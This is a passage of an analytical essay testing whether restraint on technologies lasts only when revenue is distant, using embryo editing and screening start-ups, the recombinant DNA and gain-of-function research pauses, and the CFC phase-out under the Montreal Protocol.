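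The slower estimates rest mostly on mosaicism, in which CRISPR edits some of an embryo's cells but misses others or edits them differently. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check, so a good result from those is weak evidence about the rest. CRISPR can also edit the wrong place, as it did in nearly nine in ten cells in one 2020 experiment. Newer tools cause less damage because they rewrite DNA without cutting through both strands. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported that one of them, base editing, had changed genes in human embryos without the chromosome abnormalities and large deletions that earlier methods caused (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). This removes part of the technical explanation for restraint, though a clinic would still struggle to confirm that an edit had reached every cell.

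### The companies since 2025

Several start-ups took the optimistic view. Manhattan Project was the first to announce publicly that it meant to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Its co-founder Cathy Tie, who had previously started a genetic testing company, soon renamed it Manhattan Genomics. Tie said it would prevent inherited disease. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was more open about enhancing intelligence, and asked on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. It told investors it might begin human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

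Both companies closed within months. Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, according to another WIRED article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said the company had raised some money but then could not raise more. Manhattan Genomics stopped work at the end of 2025 after its founders, Eriona Hysolli and Tie, fell out. Hysolli said the dispute was over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. Tie says the investors got their capital back.

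In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics. It has promised to work only in the United States, so it faces the same legal obstacle. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* describes two ways Tie hopes to get round it. One is to begin with mitochondrial replacement, which swaps the faulty energy-producing parts of an egg for a donor's, though that would also need new legislation. The other is to rely on state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to treatments that regulators have not approved.

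Preventive, in San Francisco, has by far the most money of the three. It raised about $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Sharma reports in *This startup wants to edit embryos* that the company has looked at places, such as the United Arab Emirates, that permit research in this area. Preventive says it will publish its results and start no human trials until it has established that editing is safe.

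At the end of October 2026, Preventive and Origin were still operating, but neither had a product. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting, gives several explanations for the shortage of capital. Denecke said few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it would make money, and expected the first customers to be parents who travelled to countries with loose IVF rules. Hysolli thought uncertainty about regulation put investors off. Will Harborne, a partner at LongGame Ventures, said ethical concerns made his firm unwilling to invest in the near future.

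Investors who stay away on ethical grounds are exercising restraint themselves, contrary to what the revenue claim assumes. But a founder's account of why nobody would fund his company is not very reliable evidence, and a single investor doesn't represent an industry. Preventive's $30 million also counts somewhat against the claim, because wealthy people put it up for a product that is illegal nearly everywhere and may take a decade to develop. The sum is small for biotechnology, but it was enough to start work. Armstrong has said he hopes for children with stronger bones and less heart disease, and investors with aims like that may not mind waiting for a return.

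### Embryo screening, which already earns money

Screening embryos for single-gene disorders is decades old. The newer and more controversial service uses *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's chance of developing a condition such as diabetes. The company reads the DNA of the parents and of a few cells from each embryo, calculates the scores and ranks the embryos for the parents, without changing the embryos' DNA.

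Nucleus Genomics in New York launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By October 2026 it was charging $9,999 and offering the service through more than 165 clinics. Parents can pay as much as $50,000 for screening, on top of IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. A few hundred customers paying around $10,000 each would bring in several million dollars, so the companies have started to earn revenue, but not much yet.

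The objections closely resemble those to editing. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, sees in the technology a vision of "mass-produced, genetically enhanced people". James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, fears that parents who have paid for a clever child will blame the child for ordinary results. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says the science does not yet support reliable estimates, and its former president Susan Klugman warned that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease as well. American companies sell the service despite these objections. British clinics may not choose embryos by polygenic score, but some patients have asked their clinic for the embryos' data and sent it to an American company.

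Disease prediction and trait prediction, both forms of embryo screening, make a closer comparison than screening and editing. Genomic Prediction, which began selling polygenic scores around 2019, and a later rival, Orchid, offered predictions only for disease and refused to predict height, IQ or eye colour. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* calls such predictions trivial extensions of what the companies already did. The laboratory work and the customers would have been the same, so the only difference was the stronger objection to predicting traits.

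This voluntary restraint lasted about five years. In 2024 Guardian journalists found a company privately offering to rank embryos by IQ, and in June 2025 Nucleus openly advertised trait selection. Orchid still screens embryos only for health.

The episode counts against the idea that restraint fails as soon as there is money to make. Companies that needed revenue turned some down for years, presumably because they thought it was wrong or feared for their reputations. But no law or licence enforced the restraint, so it depended on every capable company making the same choice, and it ended when a newcomer chose differently. This fits the revenue claim reasonably well if the claim is about how long restraint lasts rather than whether it happens at all.

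### The dates side by side

| Activity | Technically possible | Main restraint | First revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a human baby | Never demonstrated; monkeys in 2018 | US funding moratorium in 1997, national bans, UN declaration in 2005 | None |
| Cloning pets | Cats in 2001, dogs in 2005 | Very little | 2004 |
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | 2018 | US budget rider since 2015, laws in 70 countries | None |
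| Screening embryos for disease risk with polygenic scores | About 2019 | In the US, mainly professional advice | About 2019 |
| Screening embryos for IQ or height | About 2019 | Companies' own refusal | By 2024, openly in 2025 |

In the table, the three activities that earned revenue within a few years of becoming possible are on sale, and the other two are not. This fits the revenue claim, but the bans themselves rule out sales of edited babies, so the revenue that people expected when the restrictions began is a fairer guide. Congress adopted its rider in 2015, when no company was close to a product, so there was hardly anyone to object. Some people hoped to sell human cloning in 1997, but they had little money and no working method. Both restrictions therefore began without serious commercial opposition, as one would expect if the claim is right.

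Screening and editing also differ in ways unrelated to revenue. A company can sell a polygenic score in the United States without asking the FDA, but editing needs the FDA's permission, and Congress has barred the agency from considering it. A faulty edit can injure a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and that child's descendants may inherit the damage, whereas parents who rely on a wrong score have a child they might have had anyway. A cautious regulator would therefore treat the two services differently even if they earned the same amount.

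The commenter on West's announcement objected that embryo editing would take 20 to 30 years to produce smarter adults. That wait delays the benefit to the country, but it need not delay the seller's revenue. Screening companies collect their fee when they deliver the scores, decades before anyone can tell whether the predictions about Alzheimer's disease were right, and an editing clinic could charge in the same way. Slow human development therefore cannot explain why editing has no market.

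Screening may also weaken the restraint on editing. Matthijs Maas thought that technologies were easier to abandon when they offered no profitable uses along the way, and embryo editing now has one in screening. Nucleus is paying for germline editing research at Columbia and hopes eventually to sell editing to its customers. One of its scientists, Nathan Treff, co-authored the June 2026 study. The company already has clinics that offer its services and customers who have paid to influence their children's genes, neither of which Bootstrap Bio had when its money ran out.

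Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the harshest critics of the embryo-editing start-ups, told the Financial Times with regret that they cannot be stopped. People said the same about human cloning in 1998 and were wrong. But the start-ups have a technique that has already produced children, and one business, Nucleus, that can pay for further research while the ban lasts. They still need Congress to drop the rider or another country to let them operate there.

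## Pauses in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Biologists have twice paused a line of research for fear of creating a dangerous microbe, and both times they resumed it. In the 1970s they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. An industry was forming around the technique, and the rules for using it soon loosened. In the 2010s they paused some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Hardly anyone could hope to sell the results, so if restraint holds better when revenue is far off, this second restraint should have been more durable.

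### From the 1974 letter to the 1976 guidelines

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, gave up an experiment three years before anyone called for a general pause. She had planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz agreed partly because she was uneasy about genetic engineering in general.

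People had already thought of practical uses for recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a 1969 proposal by another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, to make human hormones in bacteria. In 1973 John Morrow, also from Berg's laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria, which showed the idea could work.

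In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and inserting genes from tumour viruses. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the request applied only until an international conference had assessed the risks.

Western scientists seem to have complied. But Josh Thorsteinson, in a forum comment on whether a similar pause could work for AI, points out that they had to wait only seven months and expected to resume afterwards. The Soviet state also had nothing to sell, but he adds that the pause did not stop its secret biological weapons programme from splicing DNA.

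About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria that could not survive outside them. Some attendees also wanted to head off legislation. One thought the rules were "probably the fastest route towards the science we know", according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*.

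The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines at first applied only to research NIH supported, and other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants. Most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

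Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to put the rules into law, and none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions within Congress. Universities and scientific societies had also lobbied hard against the stricter bills. Mancur Olson's point that small groups organise easily seems to apply to scientists who want to continue their research as well as to firms with a product.

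### Whether money or evidence loosened the rules

The rules loosened in stages as the first biotechnology companies grew.

| Year | Rules | Commercial events |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | July: letter asks for a pause | November: Stanford applies for a patent on the basic technique |
| 1975 | February: Asilomar conference ends the pause | |
| 1976 | June: NIH issues strict guidelines | April: Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech |
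| 1977 | September: NIH proposes its first revision | Genentech makes its first human protein in bacteria |
| 1978 | December: NIH issues looser guidelines | September: Genentech announces that it has cloned the human insulin gene |
| 1980 | January and November: NIH lowers containment requirements | June: Supreme Court allows patents on engineered organisms; October: Genentech sells shares to the public |
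| 1981 | July: NIH exempts most work with the standard laboratory strain | |
| 1982 | April: NIH replaces outright prohibitions with case-by-case review | October: regulators approve Genentech's insulin, which Eli Lilly sells |
| 1985 | | Genentech begins selling its own first product, a growth hormone |

Sales cannot have caused the relaxation, because NIH had finished most of it before anyone could buy the insulin. The first substantial sales came about nine years after the experiments of 1973, which is not especially quick. Expected sales are harder to rule out as a cause. Genentech offered its shares at $35 in October 1980 and the price briefly reached $88 on the first day, so investors clearly expected revenue. But NIH proposed its first revision in September 1977, when Genentech was seventeen months old and had no product.

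Scientists had also learned a lot about the risk. About 80% of studies used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which turned out to survive poorly in the human gut. In one NIH experiment, mice given bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus almost never caught the virus. Thousands of ordinary experiments had caused no known harm. Johnson reports that by 1982 many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 first and most, which is consistent with this reassessment of the risk.

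Academic scientists led the push for looser rules. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee considered several versions and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. In one respect, universities had more to gain from looser rules than companies did, because a university that broke the rules could lose its grants.

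Genentech synthesized its insulin gene chemically, which let it avoid the stricter containment that the guidelines required for genes taken from human cells. A rival group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in its attempt to clone insulin. Yi takes this as a sign that the guidelines did not effectively control the commercial race.

Money probably had its clearest effect on manufacturing. The guidelines restricted cultures larger than ten litres, which mattered little to most university laboratories but ruled out making a drug. NIH began granting exceptions around 1980, and Eli Lilly was among the first to get one, for insulin. NIH probably would not have revisited the limit so soon if nobody had wanted to manufacture anything.

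Some of the scientists who judged the risk had a financial interest in the research. By 1981 many leading molecular biologists advised biotechnology companies or owned shares in them, and that June a House committee held hearings on the commercialisation of academic research. Their stake may have made them optimistic, as Donald Ludwig argued happens in fisheries, but the optimists were right. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident.

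Several other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. They may have been responding to the same experiments, but fear of losing the new industry to America would have produced the same pattern. The evidence of safety looks like the main cause, and the prospect of revenue probably made NIH act on it faster. Without Genentech, the same evidence would likely have led to similar laboratory rules a few years later. If there had been a serious laboratory outbreak in 1978, it's much less clear that NIH would have relaxed its rules at all, even with Genentech.

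Some of the original restraint remains. Scientists still need special approval to give a microbe resistance to an important drug or to clone genes for the most potent toxins, even though an enormous industry has grown up around recombinant DNA. Few companies would want to do those experiments anyway. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly fifty-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk work.

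### The ferret experiments and the first gain-of-function pauses

In 2011 two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Madison, Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely infected humans and did not spread easily between them. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily among people. Critics feared that an accident or a theft could start the pandemic that the research was supposed to help prevent.

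An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details but changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. In January of that year, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both laboratories, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They ended it a year later, in January 2013, saying that work should resume in countries that had decided how to regulate it.

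The US government imposed a pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause this work voluntarily. NIH later exempted roughly half of the projects it had first identified as covered.

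The pause ended in December 2017. Under the framework that replaced it, a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them. By 2019 the panel had cleared both H5N1 laboratories to continue. Critics have long argued that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine.

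In 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asking for a stricter policy within 120 days. According to a notice quoted on the University of Maine's research compliance page, NIH ended support for such work in China and other "countries of concern", or wherever it judged oversight inadequate, and suspended its support for the rest.

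### The position in late 2026

The new policy took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for experiments that have any of seven results and could cause serious harm to society. The results include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project might produce one of these results, an independent body must confirm that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. The director of NIH called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

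The older suspension still applies. In July, NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would lift the suspension once the review body existed and agencies had issued their guidance. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, which will end in January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the affected research as paused and listed no NIH guidance.

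About 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, according to the Chinese science magazine 科技导报 (2026). Around half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some are antibody studies. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, told reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research altogether.

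### Why scientists wanted to continue without sales

Restraint is difficult only when somebody wants the activity, and few companies wanted gain-of-function research. Knowing which changes help a virus spread could improve a vaccine, but a laboratory that publishes its findings cannot charge every vaccine maker that reads them. The benefit is diffuse and may not arrive until the next pandemic.

The scientists' own rewards came much sooner. The two ferret papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* within about a year of the first public reports, and a prominent paper helps a university laboratory win the grants that pay for its staff and equipment. In that sense, the laboratories did have early income. But if grants counted as revenue, nearly all academic science would have early revenue, and time to revenue would no longer distinguish gain-of-function research from work that companies are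 eager to fund.

Governments funded gain-of-function research because they hoped to be better prepared for a pandemic. Scientists use it to predict how viruses will evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the 2026 policy, saying it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a similar argument from other specialists.

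Such research can appeal to a government but not to a firm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pandemic strikes once every 50 years on average and costs the world $10 trillion. Research that reduced the damage by 0.01% would save $1 billion per pandemic, or an average of $20 million a year. A government might spend $5 million a year on that research even if no company could earn any revenue from it.

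The same arithmetic can justify a ban. If the research carried a one in 500,000 chance each year of causing such a pandemic, the expected damage would be $20 million a year, which would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can measure the benefit or the risk nearly that precisely, so supporters and opponents of the work can both believe they are preventing pandemics. Neither side needs a commercial motive to hold its position.

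Defence is another reason to continue the research, because a government that fears a biological attack may want to know what an enemy could make. The 2026 policy does not prohibit countermeasures against biological weapons, and it lets agencies ask for a faster review of projects critical to national security.

### Public funding as a control point

Governments could pause this research without passing a law because they were funding it. NIH could write to its grant holders and tell them to stop. If the experiments had been profitable, private investors could have funded them instead, and officials would have needed some other power to stop the work.

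The U.S. Government has now extended this control well beyond individual grants. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work could count as dangerous, and their institutions must certify that the application is accurate. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report relevant work funded by other sources. Since most university biology departments depend on NIH, few would risk their funding for one experiment.

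The policy largely doesn't cover laboratories without federal money. It only encourages them to adopt equivalent procedures, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. Officials acknowledge that a complete ban would require new legislation. Foreign governments can also still fund the research. The control works well at present partly because the field has so little private money, so a long wait for commercial revenue does make restraint easier to impose.

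Control by a funder does not make restraint last, because the funder can restart work the same way it stopped it, by issuing a notice. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH in the 1970s, preferred guidelines to laws partly because they were easier to revise, and this flexibility allowed the recombinant DNA rules to change so often between 1978 and 1982. Even so, Fredrickson spent a third to a half of his working hours on the controversy for two years, and changing an act of Congress would have taken far longer.

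The arrangement also depends heavily on what the funder wants. In the 1970s, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated recombinant DNA research. NIH was in the same position in 2014, when it had to help decide how long to pause work like the ferret experiments it had funded.

### Whether a temporary pause can count as a failure

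A defender of the revenue claim can reply that both pauses were meant to be temporary. Officials said the 2014 pause would last until the government had a policy for weighing the risks and benefits, and they lifted it when they had one. The 1974 letter asked scientists to wait for a conference, and the conference took place. On this view, neither pause broke down under pressure, so neither is evidence about what makes restraint last.

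The reply is right that lifting a pause on schedule differs from abandoning a ban. Nobody had promised a permanent ban, so the 2017 decision was not a collapse of restraint. But the reply does not explain why officials chose a temporary measure. Some experts thought the research could kill millions of people, and a permanent ban would have cost industry almost nothing. If lost revenue were the main obstacle to restraint, a lasting ban should have been easy to adopt. Officials wanted the research to continue because they valued its non-commercial benefits.

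Temporary restrictions can also last when few people press for their removal, as with the American rider on embryo editing, which Congress has renewed each year. By contrast, both the scientists and their funder were waiting for the flu pause to end.

A better defence of the claim is that the activity stayed rare, so restraint may have partly held even though the experiments that started the argument resumed. The panel that took over in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, and very few laboratories do experiments like those on ferrets. Critics answer that the panel reviewed few projects because NIH sent it few, so the number of reviews is a poor guide to how much risky work went on.

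The 2017 decision also differs from NIH's relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules, which came after experiments had suggested that the danger was small. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and designed a better review, but between 2014 and 2017 nobody showed that a more transmissible flu virus was safer than people had feared. The work resumed without that evidence and without a market.

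The case does not contradict the universal versions of the claim, but it counts against the weaker idea that distant revenue predicts lasting restraint. Commercial revenue from gain-of-function results was about as remote a prospect in 2026 as in 2012, yet American policy went from a funding pause to case-by-case review and then to a ban. Covid-19, the suspicion that it came from a laboratory, and a new president probably had much more to do with the ban than the prospect of revenue did. The current restrictions are too recent to show that restraint will hold this time. By December 2026 they had been in force for nineteen months, half as long as the pause that ended in 2017.

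## Chlorofluorocarbons: restraint on a product already earning money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been on sale for more than forty years when chemists first warned that they might damage the ozone layer. By the late 1980s, when governments agreed to restrict them, annual sales exceeded $2 billion. Almost nobody makes CFCs for the restricted uses now. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that restraint lasts only where revenue is far off. Its strength depends on how much the producers stood to lose and whether their customers had alternatives.

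### A safe chemical and what it did to ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors developed them in the 1920s for refrigerators, where they replaced poisonous or flammable gases. They were also cheap, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam, cool cars and clean electronic circuit boards.

The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, which it sold as Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. By 1988 it was selling $600 million of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Another article in the newspaper, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*,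 valued the whole market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont's total sales were then about $30 billion, so CFCs brought in roughly 2% of its revenue.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last long enough to reach the stratosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them and published their theory in 1974. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

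Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns ozone into ordinary oxygen, and the second frees the chlorine atom to do it again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and can harm crops and marine life. The most common CFCs last for roughly 50 to 100 years, so the damage continues for decades after people stop releasing them.

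### Aerosols, where customers could switch

The industry first disputed the science. A DuPont vice president told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, but asked officials to wait two or three years for results from a $3–5 million research programme that it and other producers were funding. It also warned that industries linked to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

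Companies that bought CFCs began giving them up before the federal government restricted them. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required warning labels. In 1978 the federal government banned nearly all the remaining aerosol uses.

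A DuPont spokesman complained that the timetable left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". But firms that filled spray cans could switch to butane or propane, which were cheaper, or sell deodorant as a roll-on. Other companies sold these substitutes, so DuPont lost the revenue and the restriction went through anyway. This is stronger evidence against the revenue claim than anything DuPont did later, when it expected to profit from a ban.

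European producers faced the same scientific theory but kept most of their aerosol business because their governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market as a result. The difference shows that the science alone did not determine the outcome. It also suggests that revenue was not decisive, since producers on both sides of the Atlantic had revenue to defend. American consumers were more worried, and well-known brands had more to fear from those consumers than from DuPont.

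### The years when little happened

Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam were harder to change. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to these uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to fight the plan. The Alliance faced little opposition, because public interest had faded once CFCs were gone from spray cans, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation.

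The scientific case for restraint also weakened for a time. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but it lowered the figure to 2–4% in its reports of 1982 and 1983. Even a government with no industry to protect might have hesitated, so the delay cannot be attributed to revenue alone.

DuPont's research budget is better evidence. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several possible replacements, all either too toxic or too expensive. When the threat of regulation receded, the company stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Nobody would pay more for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal, so no firm had a reason to develop one. The lack of a replacement then became an argument against restricting CFCs, so CFC revenue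 delayed restraint without anyone having to lobby.

By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American aerosol market, and producers expected sales to keep growing by several per cent a year indefinitely.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible. The "ozone hole" still revived the political campaign against CFCs. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire".

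In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Steed also thought that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. That September, after the Alliance had announced a change of position, DuPont publicly supported an international limit on production.

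Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had also seen a commercial opportunity. The two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had become a poor business because the loss of the aerosol market had left American factories with too much capacity, and real prices had not risen for more than a decade. Replacements would be difficult to make and require hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out. Producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for them as for CFCs. The obstacle to selling replacements at that price was the supply of cheap CFCs, which a treaty would remove from the market.

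A rough calculation shows how attractive this could look. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of replacements that does much less damage to ozone. At five times the old price, that volume would bring in twice the old revenue. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that HCFCs would sell for double the old price, which would bring in 80% of the old revenue. These figures are revenue, not profit, and the new chemicals cost more to make, but both are far from the total loss that a ban on a firm's product normally implies.

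*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) notes that DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so the popular claim that the company supported a ban because its patents were running out is wrong.

DuPont said it followed the evidence. On 4 March 1988, almost six months after governments had agreed to halve CFC production, Heckert still wrote to senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile paper by Greenpeace, quotes the letter. Eleven days later, an international panel whose only industry member was McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, though its letter to senators gave no date for stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

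A DuPont executive later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. That may be true, but the company had studied the economics two years earlier. The panel's findings explain the timing of the announcement much better than the profits do. The profits help explain why managers accepted the decision in less than a week. DuPont also wanted credit for going first.

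### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. Each chemical counted in proportion to the ozone it could destroy, so a country could cut whichever uses were cheapest to give up. Members could also speed up the timetable for chemicals already on the list without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty.

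In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996. DuPont had testified in January 1990 that stopping by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. By 1991, DuPont executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phaseout. A company that had invested in replacements lost money every year that customers could still buy CFCs.

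The treaty also dealt with countries that might stay out and take over the business. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to sell, which strengthened the threat of trade restrictions that Scott Barrett considers credible. DuPont backed the treaty only after American officials assured it that European rivals would gain no advantage.

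Poorer countries had a reasonable objection, since industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and had caused most of the damage, while cheap refrigeration was only beginning to spread elsewhere. The treaty gave countries with low consumption per person ten extra years to meet each target. China and India still stayed out until the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching from CFCs. The fund can pay, for example, for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to work without them. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The richer countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, so the fund's money often helped create customers for the same few producers.

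In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is much less than the industry once earned from CFCs in a single year. It cost little to pay the countries that would otherwise have lost from restraint, partly because CFCs were cheap to replace.

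### What the American government thought it would cost

In 1987, members of Reagan's administration disagreed about whether to accept strict limits on CFCs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reports that an internal White House analysis helped settle the argument by showing that doing nothing would cost far more than the limits would cost industry. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA against the sceptics in his Cabinet.

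The White House economists started from the EPA's estimate that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. They valued these at about $1.3 trillion in 1987 dollars. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Both valuations imply about $1.3 million per life after discounting, and neither includes benefits to crops, fisheries or materials.

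EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated the benefits of regulating CFCs through 2075 in the trillions of dollars and the costs in the tens of billions. Few environmental policies have such a favorable ratio of benefits to costs. Benefits exceeded costs even if the United States acted alone. This changed DuPont's position as well as the government's, because a country that gains from acting alone can credibly threaten to regulate whether or not others do.

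Critics of the phase-out estimated higher costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade. Even the upper figure is less than a tenth of the benefit the White House expected from the smallest of the cuts. The estimates of lives saved depended on uncertain models of ozone loss and cancer, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the models had overstated them by a factor of ten.

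Most of those benefits would go to people not yet born, while the costs fell immediately on a few companies. Mancur Olson's account of lobbying implies that such a policy should struggle, as it did for over a decade.

### Substitutes, profits and fear

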